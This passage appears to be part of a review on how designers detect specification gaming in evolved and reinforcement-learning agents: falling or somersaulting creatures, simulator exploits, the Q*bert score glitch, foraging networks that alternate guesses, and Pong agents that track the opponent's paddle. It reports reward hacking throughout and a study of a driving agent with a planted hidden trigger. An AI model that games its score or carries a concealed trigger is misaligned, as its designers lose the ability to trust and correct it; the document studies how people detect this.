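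It also helps to show what the policy receives as input. Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrink the Atari picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and normally pass on only every fourth frame. For Space Invaders they use every third frame, because otherwise the lasers would not be visible. With every fourth frame, someone watching the full-colour game might call an agent reckless for moving into laser fire, although its network had never received a picture of a laser.

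Finally, the designer should watch some robots with median scores and some elites from earlier generations. If the median robots also hop, hopping cannot explain why the top robot came first. The earlier elites show what behaviour hopping replaced, and a plot like VINE's can help the designer find elites that behaved differently.

### Falling over and somersaulting

In 1994, Karl Sims repeatedly ran into unintended behaviour when he evolved virtual creatures whose bodies, built from blocks, evolved along with the networks that controlled them. To evolve walking, he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Seen on screen, the high-scoring creatures were tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

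The video and the definition of the score together explain why falling over worked. A tall body stores energy in its height, and falling turns that energy into speed. If a pole 20 metres tall tips over without sliding, its centre moves ten metres sideways, which over ten seconds averages a metre a second. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle, with no friction and no effort of its own, until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measuring its speed. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes some outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

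Krcah's jumpers, the very tall creatures with nearly tenfold improvements, succeeded in a similar way. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about seven, but a few had tower-like bodies and scored well by standing still. He therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, which seemed to require the whole creature to leave the ground.

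The video showed a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the bottom of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung its foot upward. Since the score was based on the foot's height, a longer pole could earn a higher score without a stronger kick. Krcah's new rule had closed the first loophole but rewarded tall bodies in a new way, and anyone who knew the rule could easily see this in the video.

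### Movements that break the laws of physics

Some videos show a physically impossible movement but not what in the simulator allows it. Some of the swimmers that Sims evolved swam at unrealistic speeds while rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which calculates speeds and forces at the start of each short time step and treats them as constant until the next one.

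Fast movements make this approximation much worse. For a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Take steps of a thousandth of a second and suppose that nothing slows the part down. At one swing a second, it gains about 4% more energy every second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. The twitching was therefore a source of free energy, and the simulator that Sims described in print uses a more accurate method that shortens the time step when its estimated error is too large.

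His jumping creatures exploited a separate bug, in the code that handles collisions. When they knocked the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar experience with soft robots made of small cells. The score indicated fast travel, but the video showed tiny bodies vibrating as they drifted across the ground. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. With only a few cells, the steps were so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out again, and each push gave the robot energy it had not produced itself.

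A viewer could notice the vibration and the small bodies, but would have to read the code that chose the time step to see how they were linked. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the simulator calculated the step. Together, these changes made movement more realistic, but that result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The team could have tested the effect of the time step by shortening it alone and rerunning the same tiny robot.

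### Robots that succeed when they should not be able to

In the next case, the warning was slow evolution rather than a high score. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A slowdown like that could come from a harder task, a poor setting in the algorithm or bad luck.

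The video showed the arm slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that the momentum swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target. An arm with a working main motor would not need to move this way, but the change to the simulator had completely disabled that motor. The video narrowed the search from the entire experiment to one joint, and sending a command directly to the motor would then be enough to confirm the fault.

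Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best individual of each type, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. The arm could still put the box in a wide range of positions, although they had expected it only to push the box around clumsily.

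In the recording, the arm pushed the box towards its base, then swept across the table fast enough for the box to force the fingers apart, and the gripper closed firmly around it. The researchers had removed the command that opened the fingers, but the fingers could evidently still move if something pushed them hard enough. The researchers needed to investigate little further, because they knew exactly what they had disabled and could see how the arm got around it.

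A six-legged robot built on the same algorithm surprised Antoine Cully and colleagues even more. They wanted a large collection of gaits so that the robot could keep walking after damage, and they classified each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the archive would contain no gait in which every foot stayed off the ground, but the finished archive had one, in which the robot walked without using its feet.

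In the video, the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. This is a legitimate solution to the problem as the team had posed it, rather than the broken contact sensor or other physics bug one might suspect. The robot starts on its feet and so should have some contact with the ground, but the scoring excludes the first few tenths of a second to measure only the settled gait, which gives the robot time to turn over.

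### Q\*bert and the limits of watching

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes each cube's colour by landing on it, while being chased by enemies. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched their evolved policies play the version for the Atari 2600 console, they saw two unusual ways of scoring.

One agent jumped off the pyramid whenever an enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, the agent scored points, and the cycle began again. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points for a new one. In a later collection, Lehman and colleagues, including two of the same three researchers, instead say that a known bug prevents the game from counting the fall as a lost life. The agent's movements fit both explanations, but the Atari Compendium, an online catalogue of bugs in Atari games, supports the second. It lists a nearly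 identical trick in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid with the snake Coily close behind and keeps the life. Logging the number of lives at each step would have shown which explanation was correct.

The other agent finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink, and the agent rapidly gained points. By the time limit it had nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the game behaved this way "for a reason unknown to us".

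In 22 of 30 fresh runs, the same network got a low score. Its average over all 30 was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give roughly those figures, so the average is not close to the score of any game the agent played. Only the starting conditions varied, so the glitch must depend on something those conditions affected, such as the agent's position or timing.

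The video was convincing evidence that something was wrong with the game. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right". He added that he did not know the Atari version's code and doubted the arcade game would behave the same way.

Several players of old Atari games then suspected the emulator, which was reasonable given the many faults researchers have found in Atari software. But in a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a player reported producing the glitch on his own console. He followed the agent's moves but paused for a split second when the level ended before moving again. The Atari Compendium also describes the pause as the difference. Without it, the same sequence on a real console or an emulator makes a red Coily appear, and the next round begins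 normally. This evidence counts strongly against a fault in the researchers' emulator. It came from people repeating the behaviour with a small change, and watching the original video could not have provided it.

It still did not explain what the pause did inside the game. In July 2020, a user called ChildOfCv proposed an answer in another thread, started by LS650 (2018). The game ends a level when a bonus timer reaches zero, and it stores this timer in memory directly after a list of the horizontal positions of objects coming down the pyramid. An older bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If that carries him past the bottom row, the game would overwrite the timer with his position. The timer would then never reach zero, so the level would never end, and Coily would be off the screen.

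This mechanism is plausible and accounts for both the endless level and the missing enemy, but it doesn't yet explain why the pause matters. ChildOfCv called it "just theory" and had not reproduced the glitch on a system that displays the console's memory. The theory would be easy to test on such a system. If the theory is right, Coily's position should keep overwriting the timer during the glitch, and setting the timer to zero while blocking those writes should end the level. The thread ends at that post without anyone confirming the theory, so the cause of the most famous score in the Q\*bert experiments still appears unproven.

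*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more recent Atari bug, in Montezuma's Revenge, and illustrates it frame by frame, from the agent's jump off a rope to its contact with a platform where a skull patrols. Earlier research had found that the key in the first room reappears after a delay, so an agent can go back for the key and repeat the process indefinitely, collecting reward without leaving the level. Together with the frames, this fact explains why the behaviour earns reward. To block it, the researchers' program checks the picture for signs of the glitch whenever a reward arrives, including whether the agent is in the first room, and abandons the attempt if it finds them.

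### Choosing which individuals and episodes to watch

A designer who watches only the top scorer will miss exploits that score lower. Suppose the best walking robot covers 14 metres and another, helped by the friction error, slides 9 metres on its side. An ordinary algorithm would soon discard the sliding robot, and the error would go unnoticed until a later robot exploited it well enough to become the top scorer.

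MAP-Elites would keep the slider if it were the best of its type. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes how the algorithm fills its archive. The user first chooses the features that define a type, and the algorithm tests some random individuals. It then repeatedly picks a stored individual at random, copies and mutates it, and tests the result. The mutant, which may be a different type from its parent, replaces the stored individual of its own type only if it performs better. Building one archive for the six-legged robot took 40 million of these steps and about two weeks on one multi-core computer.

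The elbow-walker stayed in the archive because it competed only with other robots that kept their feet off the ground, and not with those that walked on their feet. It was also easy to find because it occupied a place that the researchers had expected to be empty. Listing in advance the types that ought to be impossible takes little effort, and any individual of a listed type that turns up should be among the first to watch.

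The archive can still separate only behaviours that differ in the chosen features. If the designer classifies robots only by weight and height, a walker and a slider with the same body compete for one place, and the archive keeps only the faster one. Adding features separates more behaviours but produces more videos to watch. Dividing each of six foot-contact measurements into five bands gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types. Watching a ten-second video of each would take more than 43 hours.

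One long episode can be too much to watch as well, and summary methods try to pick out the useful parts. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, works with agents that estimate the future reward from each available action. It calculates the importance of a situation as the highest of these estimates minus the lowest:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate for taking action a in situation s. If a robot at the edge of a platform expects 20 points from stepping back and −50 from stepping forward, the importance is 70. On open ground, where it expects 20 points from one direction and 19 from another, it is 1. The summary consists of short clips around the most important situations, and a variant of the method also avoids clips that are too similar to each other.

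This is a reasonable way to show people what an agent does when its choice matters, but it could easily miss an exploit. In the Q\*bert glitch, the agent kept scoring points while hopping around apparently at random. An agent that had learned to expect those points would give nearly the same high estimate to every move, so the importance would be close to zero during the glitch.

The method does not work for many evolved policies. The networks of Chrabaszcz and colleagues take the action with the highest output, but selection depended only on the total score, so nothing required the outputs to estimate reward. For these agents, a designer can instead pick the moments when the score rises fastest and the fresh runs with the highest and lowest scores. The designer should also include a few random clips, since any rule for finding odd moments depends on someone's idea of what will be odd.

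### What the viewer needs to recognise

Watching the robots worked well because their task was a visible movement, and anyone can see that a creature is falling instead of walking. According to the Tsukuba post, the same kind of failure could occur in more opaque problems, where there is no movement to watch. A video of GenProg's broken programs would not have shown the file deletions that gave them perfect scores.

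Replay also reveals an exploit only if the exploit looks different from success. A robot that gains a few centimetres per step from low friction may just seem to have a good stride. Repeated replays on the same course can't distinguish a robot that turns left at a fixed time from one that steers using its camera.

Viewers can miss even a visible fault if they don't know what a proper solution looks like. Lehman and colleagues include Marc Schoenauer's account of an attempt to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very highly on a standard geological measure, and the experimenters were delighted. They could not have seen the problem themselves, but an expert recognised the layouts as chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

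Familiarity can also lead a viewer to explain more than a replay shows. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues dived to the bottom, fired left and right and soon died when its oxygen ran out. They write that it could not detect the lack of oxygen, but the video shows only that it didn't come up for air. Its network may not have responded to the oxygen gauge, or it may have responded without having evolved the moves needed to surface.

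## What people infer from watching an agent

When a robot follows a bend, most viewers will conclude that it saw the bend. On the practice course that always bends left, it could equally well be using a timer. It follows from basic probability theory that no number of replays on that course can distinguish these two explanations.

### Why identical replays can have different causes

In the standard mathematical description of such tasks, a Markov decision process, a replay is a chain of states and actions. The environment starts in a state s₀, the policy π picks an action a₀, the environment moves to a new state s₁, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

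P(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ].

The start-state probability P(s₀) and the transition probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) are properties of the environment. The policy contributes only π(aₜ | sₜ), the probability that it picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and only for states the robot reached. For an agent with memory, sₜ must represent everything the agent has observed so far, but the formula has the same form.

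Suppose policy A turns left after three seconds, and policy B turns left when the camera shows a left bend. On the practice course, the camera always first shows the bend at three seconds, so A and B choose the same action in every state that occurs. Every possible replay is therefore equally probable under both policies.

To see how this should affect a viewer's beliefs, divide the probability of a replay under A by its probability under B. The environment's terms cancel, leaving

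P(τ | A) / P(τ | B) = ∏ₜ [ π_A(aₜ | sₜ) / π_B(aₜ | sₜ) ].

By Bayes' rule, a viewer should multiply the odds of camera steering against a timer by the ratio of each replay's probability under the two explanations. Here that ratio is 1 for every replay, so the odds should not change. A designer who began by thinking camera steering three times as likely as a timer should still think so after a thousand replays, however convincing they look.

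The argument applies only to policies that agree in every state the agent reaches. A replay is still evidence against any explanation that predicts different actions. If the course bends right, and A turns left with 99% probability while B does so with 1%, a single left turn multiplies the odds in favour of A by 99.

An ordinary course rarely produces such states by chance. If 1% of runs include one, 30 fresh runs have a 74% chance of including none, and the designer needs about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Two networks can also pick the same action as each other in every possible state and still work differently inside. No course can distinguish them, so the designer would have to examine their parts.

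Inferring goals from behaviour has a similar problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that demonstrations identify a reward only up to a class of equivalent rewards. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is best. An agent that avoids ghosts in Pacman is a more troublesome case for a designer, because it may have been rewarded for staying alive or for eating dots, which it can only do while alive.

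### The foraging networks that ignored their food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune encountered this problem while studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses what it knew about an old one. Lehman and colleagues describe how the agents met objects such as apples and mushrooms several times, and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks. The agents would have to learn them during their lives by changing their connection strengths.

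However, the researchers always alternated food and poison. A network could do well by reversing its most recent reward, which led it to eat every other item without identifying any of them.

Suppose a lifetime consists of 20 items of four kinds. The alternating rule guesses at the first item and is then right every time, so it averages 19.5 out of 20. A network that learned which items were poisonous would have to guess once for each kind, so it would average two mistakes and score 18. In this example the shortcut is simpler than learning and scores higher, so selection would favour it.

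If the order is random and each item is equally likely to be food or poison, the same rule is right half the time, because the last item doesn't help predict the next. Shuffling a fixed set leaves the next item slightly predictable. With ten foods and ten poisons, the item after a food is poison in 10 cases out of 19, or about 53%.

A replay under the original conditions would have shown an agent eating food and leaving poison alone, as the researchers hoped. The networks' wiring revealed the shortcut. High-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input, and a network that receives no information about an item cannot be recognising it.

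This ruled out the intended explanation, but the researchers found the right one only after what Lehman and colleagues call a closer analysis. The researchers then solved the problem by randomising the order. They were lucky that the networks were so sparse, because a network with thousands of useless connections could follow the same rule without looking suspicious.

### A lure or a memorised sequence?

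Besides naming cues, viewers often describe a movement by its supposed purpose. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play Pong, in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers first thought it had learned to "lure" the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top.

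The screen showed the opponent low and the ball going high. An observer who calls this a "lure" is also claiming that the agent's earlier moves depended on where the opponent was or would go. But a policy that never used the opponent's position could produce the same game if the opponent always responded in the same way.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) use similar language about a Pacman agent that does not take the shortest path to a pill. They ask whether it is afraid of a nearby ghost or has failed to recognise the path. When they remove the ghost from the picture, the agent chooses the shortest path, and they take this as a sign of fear. The comparison is good evidence that the ghost affected this choice. Calling the effect fear suggests that the agent would also avoid ghosts in other situations, which this comparison does not show.

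To look beyond their first impression of the Pong agent, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps, which are heat maps showing where changes to the picture most affect the network's output. Their method blurs one small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures the change. The altered frame is

Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it. If a pixel of the ball has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy, it becomes 0.2 where M is 1 and 0.6 where M is 0.5.

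The network gives each action a raw score, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities. The saliency of a patch is half the squared distance between the scores before and after blurring:

S = ½ ‖u − u′‖².

Suppose the scores for up, down and stay are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0). Blurring the ball changes them to (1.0, 1.0, −1.0), so S = ½ × (1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625, and the probability of moving up falls from 79% to 47%. Blurring a corner of the background changes only the first score, to 1.9, so S = 0.005. The map would show a bright spot at the ball and almost nothing in the corner. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for a patch every five pixels, so each 80-by-80-pixel frame needs 256 blurs.

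A weakness of the formula is that S can be large even when the probabilities do not change. For example, if blurring a patch raised all three scores by 1, S would be 1.5, more than twice the value for the ball. The researchers used raw scores because these produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

While the Pong agent was getting into position for its winning shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and barely highlighted even the ball. After the agent played the shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a perfectly predictable game by executing "a precise series of actions", and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

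This second explanation is more specific than the first, but they did not test it either. Their method blurs only the current frame, not the earlier ones. The network had a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames and relied very little on the latest one. The ball would therefore be dark on the map whether the network had memorised a sequence or was remembering the ball.

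The same paper has some evidence that memory mattered. Shrinking the values in the network's memory by 1% changed the Pong agent's output most just before the ball reached the paddle. Greydanus and colleagues call this result preliminary because the network might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Changing the ball's path or the opponent's movements would have tested memorisation more directly. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) mentions later tests of this kind, which showed that saliency maps alone can mislead people. Other Pong agents turned out to follow the opponent's paddle.

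A saliency map can still help researchers decide what to examine next. Greydanus and colleagues examined the rewards in Ms. Pacman after noticing that several partly trained agents did not track the ghosts. They found that an agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check this in the environment, but the researchers did not test whether adding a penalty would make the agents avoid ghosts.

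### Early studies of viewers

Greydanus and colleagues also built agents with a known shortcut, to see whether saliency maps would reveal it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded an expert agent's most likely move. One set of agents learned to copy the expert. Control agents learned the same task with random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the picture. All the agents played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps, however, differed clearly in all three games tested.

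They then showed 31 students a video of each kind of agent playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students answered again after watching the same videos with saliency maps. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). The share who chose the agent with the shortcut fell from 48.4% to 25.8%, and the share who could not tell stayed at 16.1%.

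These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The paper reports no significance test, and no comparison group viewed the agents twice without the maps, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have helped. With the maps, 21 of the 31 students said the agent with the shortcut relied mainly on the hint pixels. At least three of them therefore spotted the cue but did not choose the control agent as more robust.

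Olson and colleagues tested a different aid, the counterfactual image, which is a picture of the game altered as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. If the altered picture is missing an alien, that alien probably mattered to the original choice. If an object stays the same in picture after picture, the agent probably does not use it.

Two agents learned to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. For one agent, the part of the screen that contained its own cannon was masked. That agent needed 160 million game steps to play well but ended with almost the same average score as the normal agent.

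The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning and what it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the barriers or the cannon. They then studied ten pictures for each agent and answered again. Half saw altered pictures generated by a neural network. The other half saw recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently. These were chosen from 25 million frames for their similarity to the original, as measured using the agent's network.

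| Pictures shown after the video | Chose the flawed agent: before | After | Named its blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Before seeing the pictures, none of the 36 people who had chosen the right agent from the videos named the right blind spot. If they had picked one of the four objects at random, about nine would have been correct. The videos evidently led them towards wrong explanations. One participant saw that the barriers had more damage on the cannon's side and thought the malfunctioning agent couldn't see them.

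The generated pictures clearly helped. Olson and colleagues used Pearson's chi-square test, but they give two conflicting p-values for the improvement from 17 to 27 (0.0011 and 10⁻⁹), and the test treats answers from the same people as if they came from different people. It is safer to compare the final counts in the two separate groups, 27 of 30 and 14 of 30, which gives a chi-square of 13.0 and a p-value of about 0.0003. Both groups also saw highlighted differences and a chart of their own answers, so these extras cannot by themselves explain the gap.

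The decline from 19 to 14 with recorded frames could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but many of those participants said they found the pictures confusing. The nearest recorded frame often differed from the original in ways unrelated to the agent's choice. In one example, the cannon was in a different place, which hid the flaw participants were looking for.

A picture can help people reach the right answer even if it wrongly predicts what the agent would do. Huber and colleagues later generated pictures with the same method and fed them to the two Space Invaders agents. The normal agent took the predicted action only 18% of the time and the flawed agent 17%. These rates may be somewhat low because each picture replaced four frames, which removed any sign of motion. Still, participants probably succeeded mainly because the cannon never moved in the flawed agent's pictures.

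Huber and colleagues developed another way to generate such pictures and tried it on a harder task. They trained three Pacman agents, rewarding one for surviving, one for eating power pills and one according to the game's normal scoring, which gives the most points for eating ghosts while they are blue. Participants saw five stills from each agent's games and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, for a maximum score of three.

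After exclusions, the 30 people who saw only the original pictures averaged 0.80. The 28 who also saw counterfactual images made with the older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. One-tailed Mann-Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of scores in two groups, found higher scores with the new method than with the original pictures alone (p = 0.001) and than with the older method (p = 0.038).

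The exclusions may have exaggerated these differences. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and removed, among others, those who never looked at the counterfactual images. Nobody in the group without images could fail that check, so the other two groups may have ended up with more careful participants.

Better scores on the first task did not help participants with the second, which was to choose which of two agents would survive longer or collect more points. The groups did not differ significantly on this second task. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of Pacman, since people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. They also cite an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to well-chosen game states gave no further benefit.

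### More recent studies

In most of these studies, researchers chose what participants would see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead let viewers search a library of recorded clips. For a simulated car on a motorway, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, then refine the request after watching the results. Searching makes it easier to find rare situations in which two explanations predict different actions, but it cannot help if no such situation occurred during recording.

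Amitai and colleagues tested their search tool on a driving agent with a hidden trigger. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 in a particular position relative to another car, then switched to a policy that tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI looked for the trigger, eight with the search tool and five with a fixed summary made by HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers report better results with the search tool and describe participants forming and rejecting their own hypotheses. Because the groups were so small, the advantage is only suggestive.

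*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study that is less favourable to explanation tools. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with rewards for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online and showed each person four kinds of explanation. Participants had to choose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated their confidence. Each kind of explanation received 400 answers.

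| What participants saw | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

The most useful explanation was in effect a short replay, and it alone clearly beat guessing for all four goals. Towers and colleagues had chosen goals that should lead to visibly different behaviour, so watching ought to work. Even so, accuracy fell to 40.5% for the agent that ate dots, which participants most often mistook for the one that hunted pills and ghosts.

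Participants who were shown saliency maps did no better than guessing when asked to identify the agent's goal, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the network would use the same parts of the picture as they would. Participants were confident in almost half of their answers about the maps, but those answers were no more reliable than guesses.

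The study also provides a rare measurement of how people assign goals to an agent. When participants read only a description of the next action, they chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible, and say that this needs further research. Their counts give this limited support, because participants chose hunting pills and ghosts least often (59 times), even though that is also a sensible way to play.

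### Planted flaws and unknown ones

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each study counted as a correct answer. In the Space Invaders study, the researchers knew that the agent couldn't use its cannon's position, because they had removed it from the input. Huber et al. and Towers et al. checked answers mainly against the reward used in training. An agent trained to eat power pills might have learned to follow some other cue that usually led to them, and a participant who noticed this could have received no credit. These two studies therefore measure how well people guess the reward, which the designer already knows, and provide less evidence about whether people can discover the mechanism behind the agent's behaviour.

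Visual aids can help people spot a planted flaw. The evidence is good for generated counterfactual images in one game and weaker for saliency maps. But the participants in the Space Invaders study knew that one of the two agents had a malfunction, and they had a list of four possible blind spots. The students looking for the driving agent's trigger also knew that one existed. A designer who replays an elite usually has one agent, no list and no particular reason to suspect a flaw.

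False alarms therefore matter, but none of these studies measured how often viewers would find fault with a sound agent shown alone. Suppose 5 of every 100 elites have a hidden flaw, and a viewer flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. The viewer will flag about 14 agents, of which only four or five will be flawed. The same viewer would look far more reliable if the flawed agent were shown beside a sound one.

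## Changing the environment to test an explanation

A designer who suspects that the robot on the left-bending course uses a timer can lengthen the straight, so that the bend comes after five seconds instead of three. If the robot uses a timer, it will still turn at three seconds and hit the wall, whereas if it waits until it sees the bend, it will turn at five. Lengthening the straight is an intervention, a deliberate change made to test whether an agent behaves as an explanation predicts.

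Mirroring the course so that it bends right would be a weaker test. A robot that steers by camera but has only practised left turns might crash there too. Because both explanations allow for a crash, the designer would learn little from seeing one.

### Designing the test

An explanation has to be specific enough that an experiment could contradict it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed published explanations of game-playing agents and found some that had no obvious test. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend stating which objects seem to matter, what the agent has learned about them and how it behaves as a result.

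One explanation of how an agent plays Pong might be that it has learned to move its paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle. The obvious alternative is that it tracks the ball. In the ordinary game, the two explanations predict almost the same moves, because the program that controls the opponent keeps the opponent's paddle close to the height of the ball. They predict different moves if the opponent's paddle stops while the ball is on its way to the agent.

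| Explanation | Ordinary game | Opponent's paddle stays still while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the ball | Returns most balls | Returns most balls |
| The agent follows the opponent's paddle | Returns most balls | Stops level with the opponent's paddle and misses most balls |

A few balls can be enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that in the altered game a ball-follower would return 90% of balls and a paddle-follower 20%. If the agent returns one of the first five, the probability of that result under ball-following, divided by its probability under paddle-following, is

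(0.9 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.0011.

The odds therefore move by a factor of about 900 towards paddle-following.

Results vary from game to game, so researchers estimate these percentages by running many episodes with different seeds. To draw conclusions about a training method, they also need several separately trained networks. A thousand episodes with one saved policy provide a lot of evidence about that policy, but another run of the same algorithm might have produced a network that follows the ball.

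Finally, the test needs a control, a change that alters the scene about as much but leaves the suspected cue unchanged. In Pong, the designer could draw the opponent's paddle a few pixels further from the edge of the screen and let it track the ball as usual. Under both explanations, this should make no difference. If the agent's return rate falls from 90% to 85% with the control and to 20% with the frozen paddle, the unfamiliar image probably accounts for only a small part of the drop to 20%.

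### The Pong agents that depended on their opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut while building agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, then choose an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. In the Pong example the researchers inspected, the tree relied on the difference in height between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

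The researchers then looked at how the opponent moves. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which they think makes the paddle the more reliable cue.

To test the explanation, they used one version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but still plays, and another in which it stops moving after returning the ball. With the opponent invisible, the readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to about the level of random play. The networks had played well before, and their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. Nothing in the maps indicated that hiding one paddle would leave the networks unable to return the ball.

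Delfosse and colleagues next removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new readable agents. In ordinary Pong, where a game ends when one side reaches 21 points, these agents won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. They could also play against the invisible opponent. Hiding the opponent evidently does not make the game impossible, so that does not explain the original agents' poor scores.

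Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), who include members of the earlier team, repeated the frozen-paddle test with more algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They used HackAtari, a collection of Atari games altered by changing values in a game's memory while it runs. In Pong, HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value.

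The experiment used agents trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms, with 30 episodes for each combination of agent and game. None of the agents had trained on the altered game. Each score below is the average winning margin over the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of extreme games.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent still while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
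| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human beginners | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. Freezing the paddle probably also makes the opponent start its next return from an old position, so it has further to go. This should make the opponent easier to beat, so it cannot account for the losses.

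The IMPALA agents' score fell by only three points, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of the algorithm that might have helped. But these agents also had a more complex network than most of the others and ran through separate software, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The form of the input also mattered. PPO agents that saw simplified pictures showing only the objects scored 18 in the ordinary game and still won by 12 in the altered one.

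### People as a comparison

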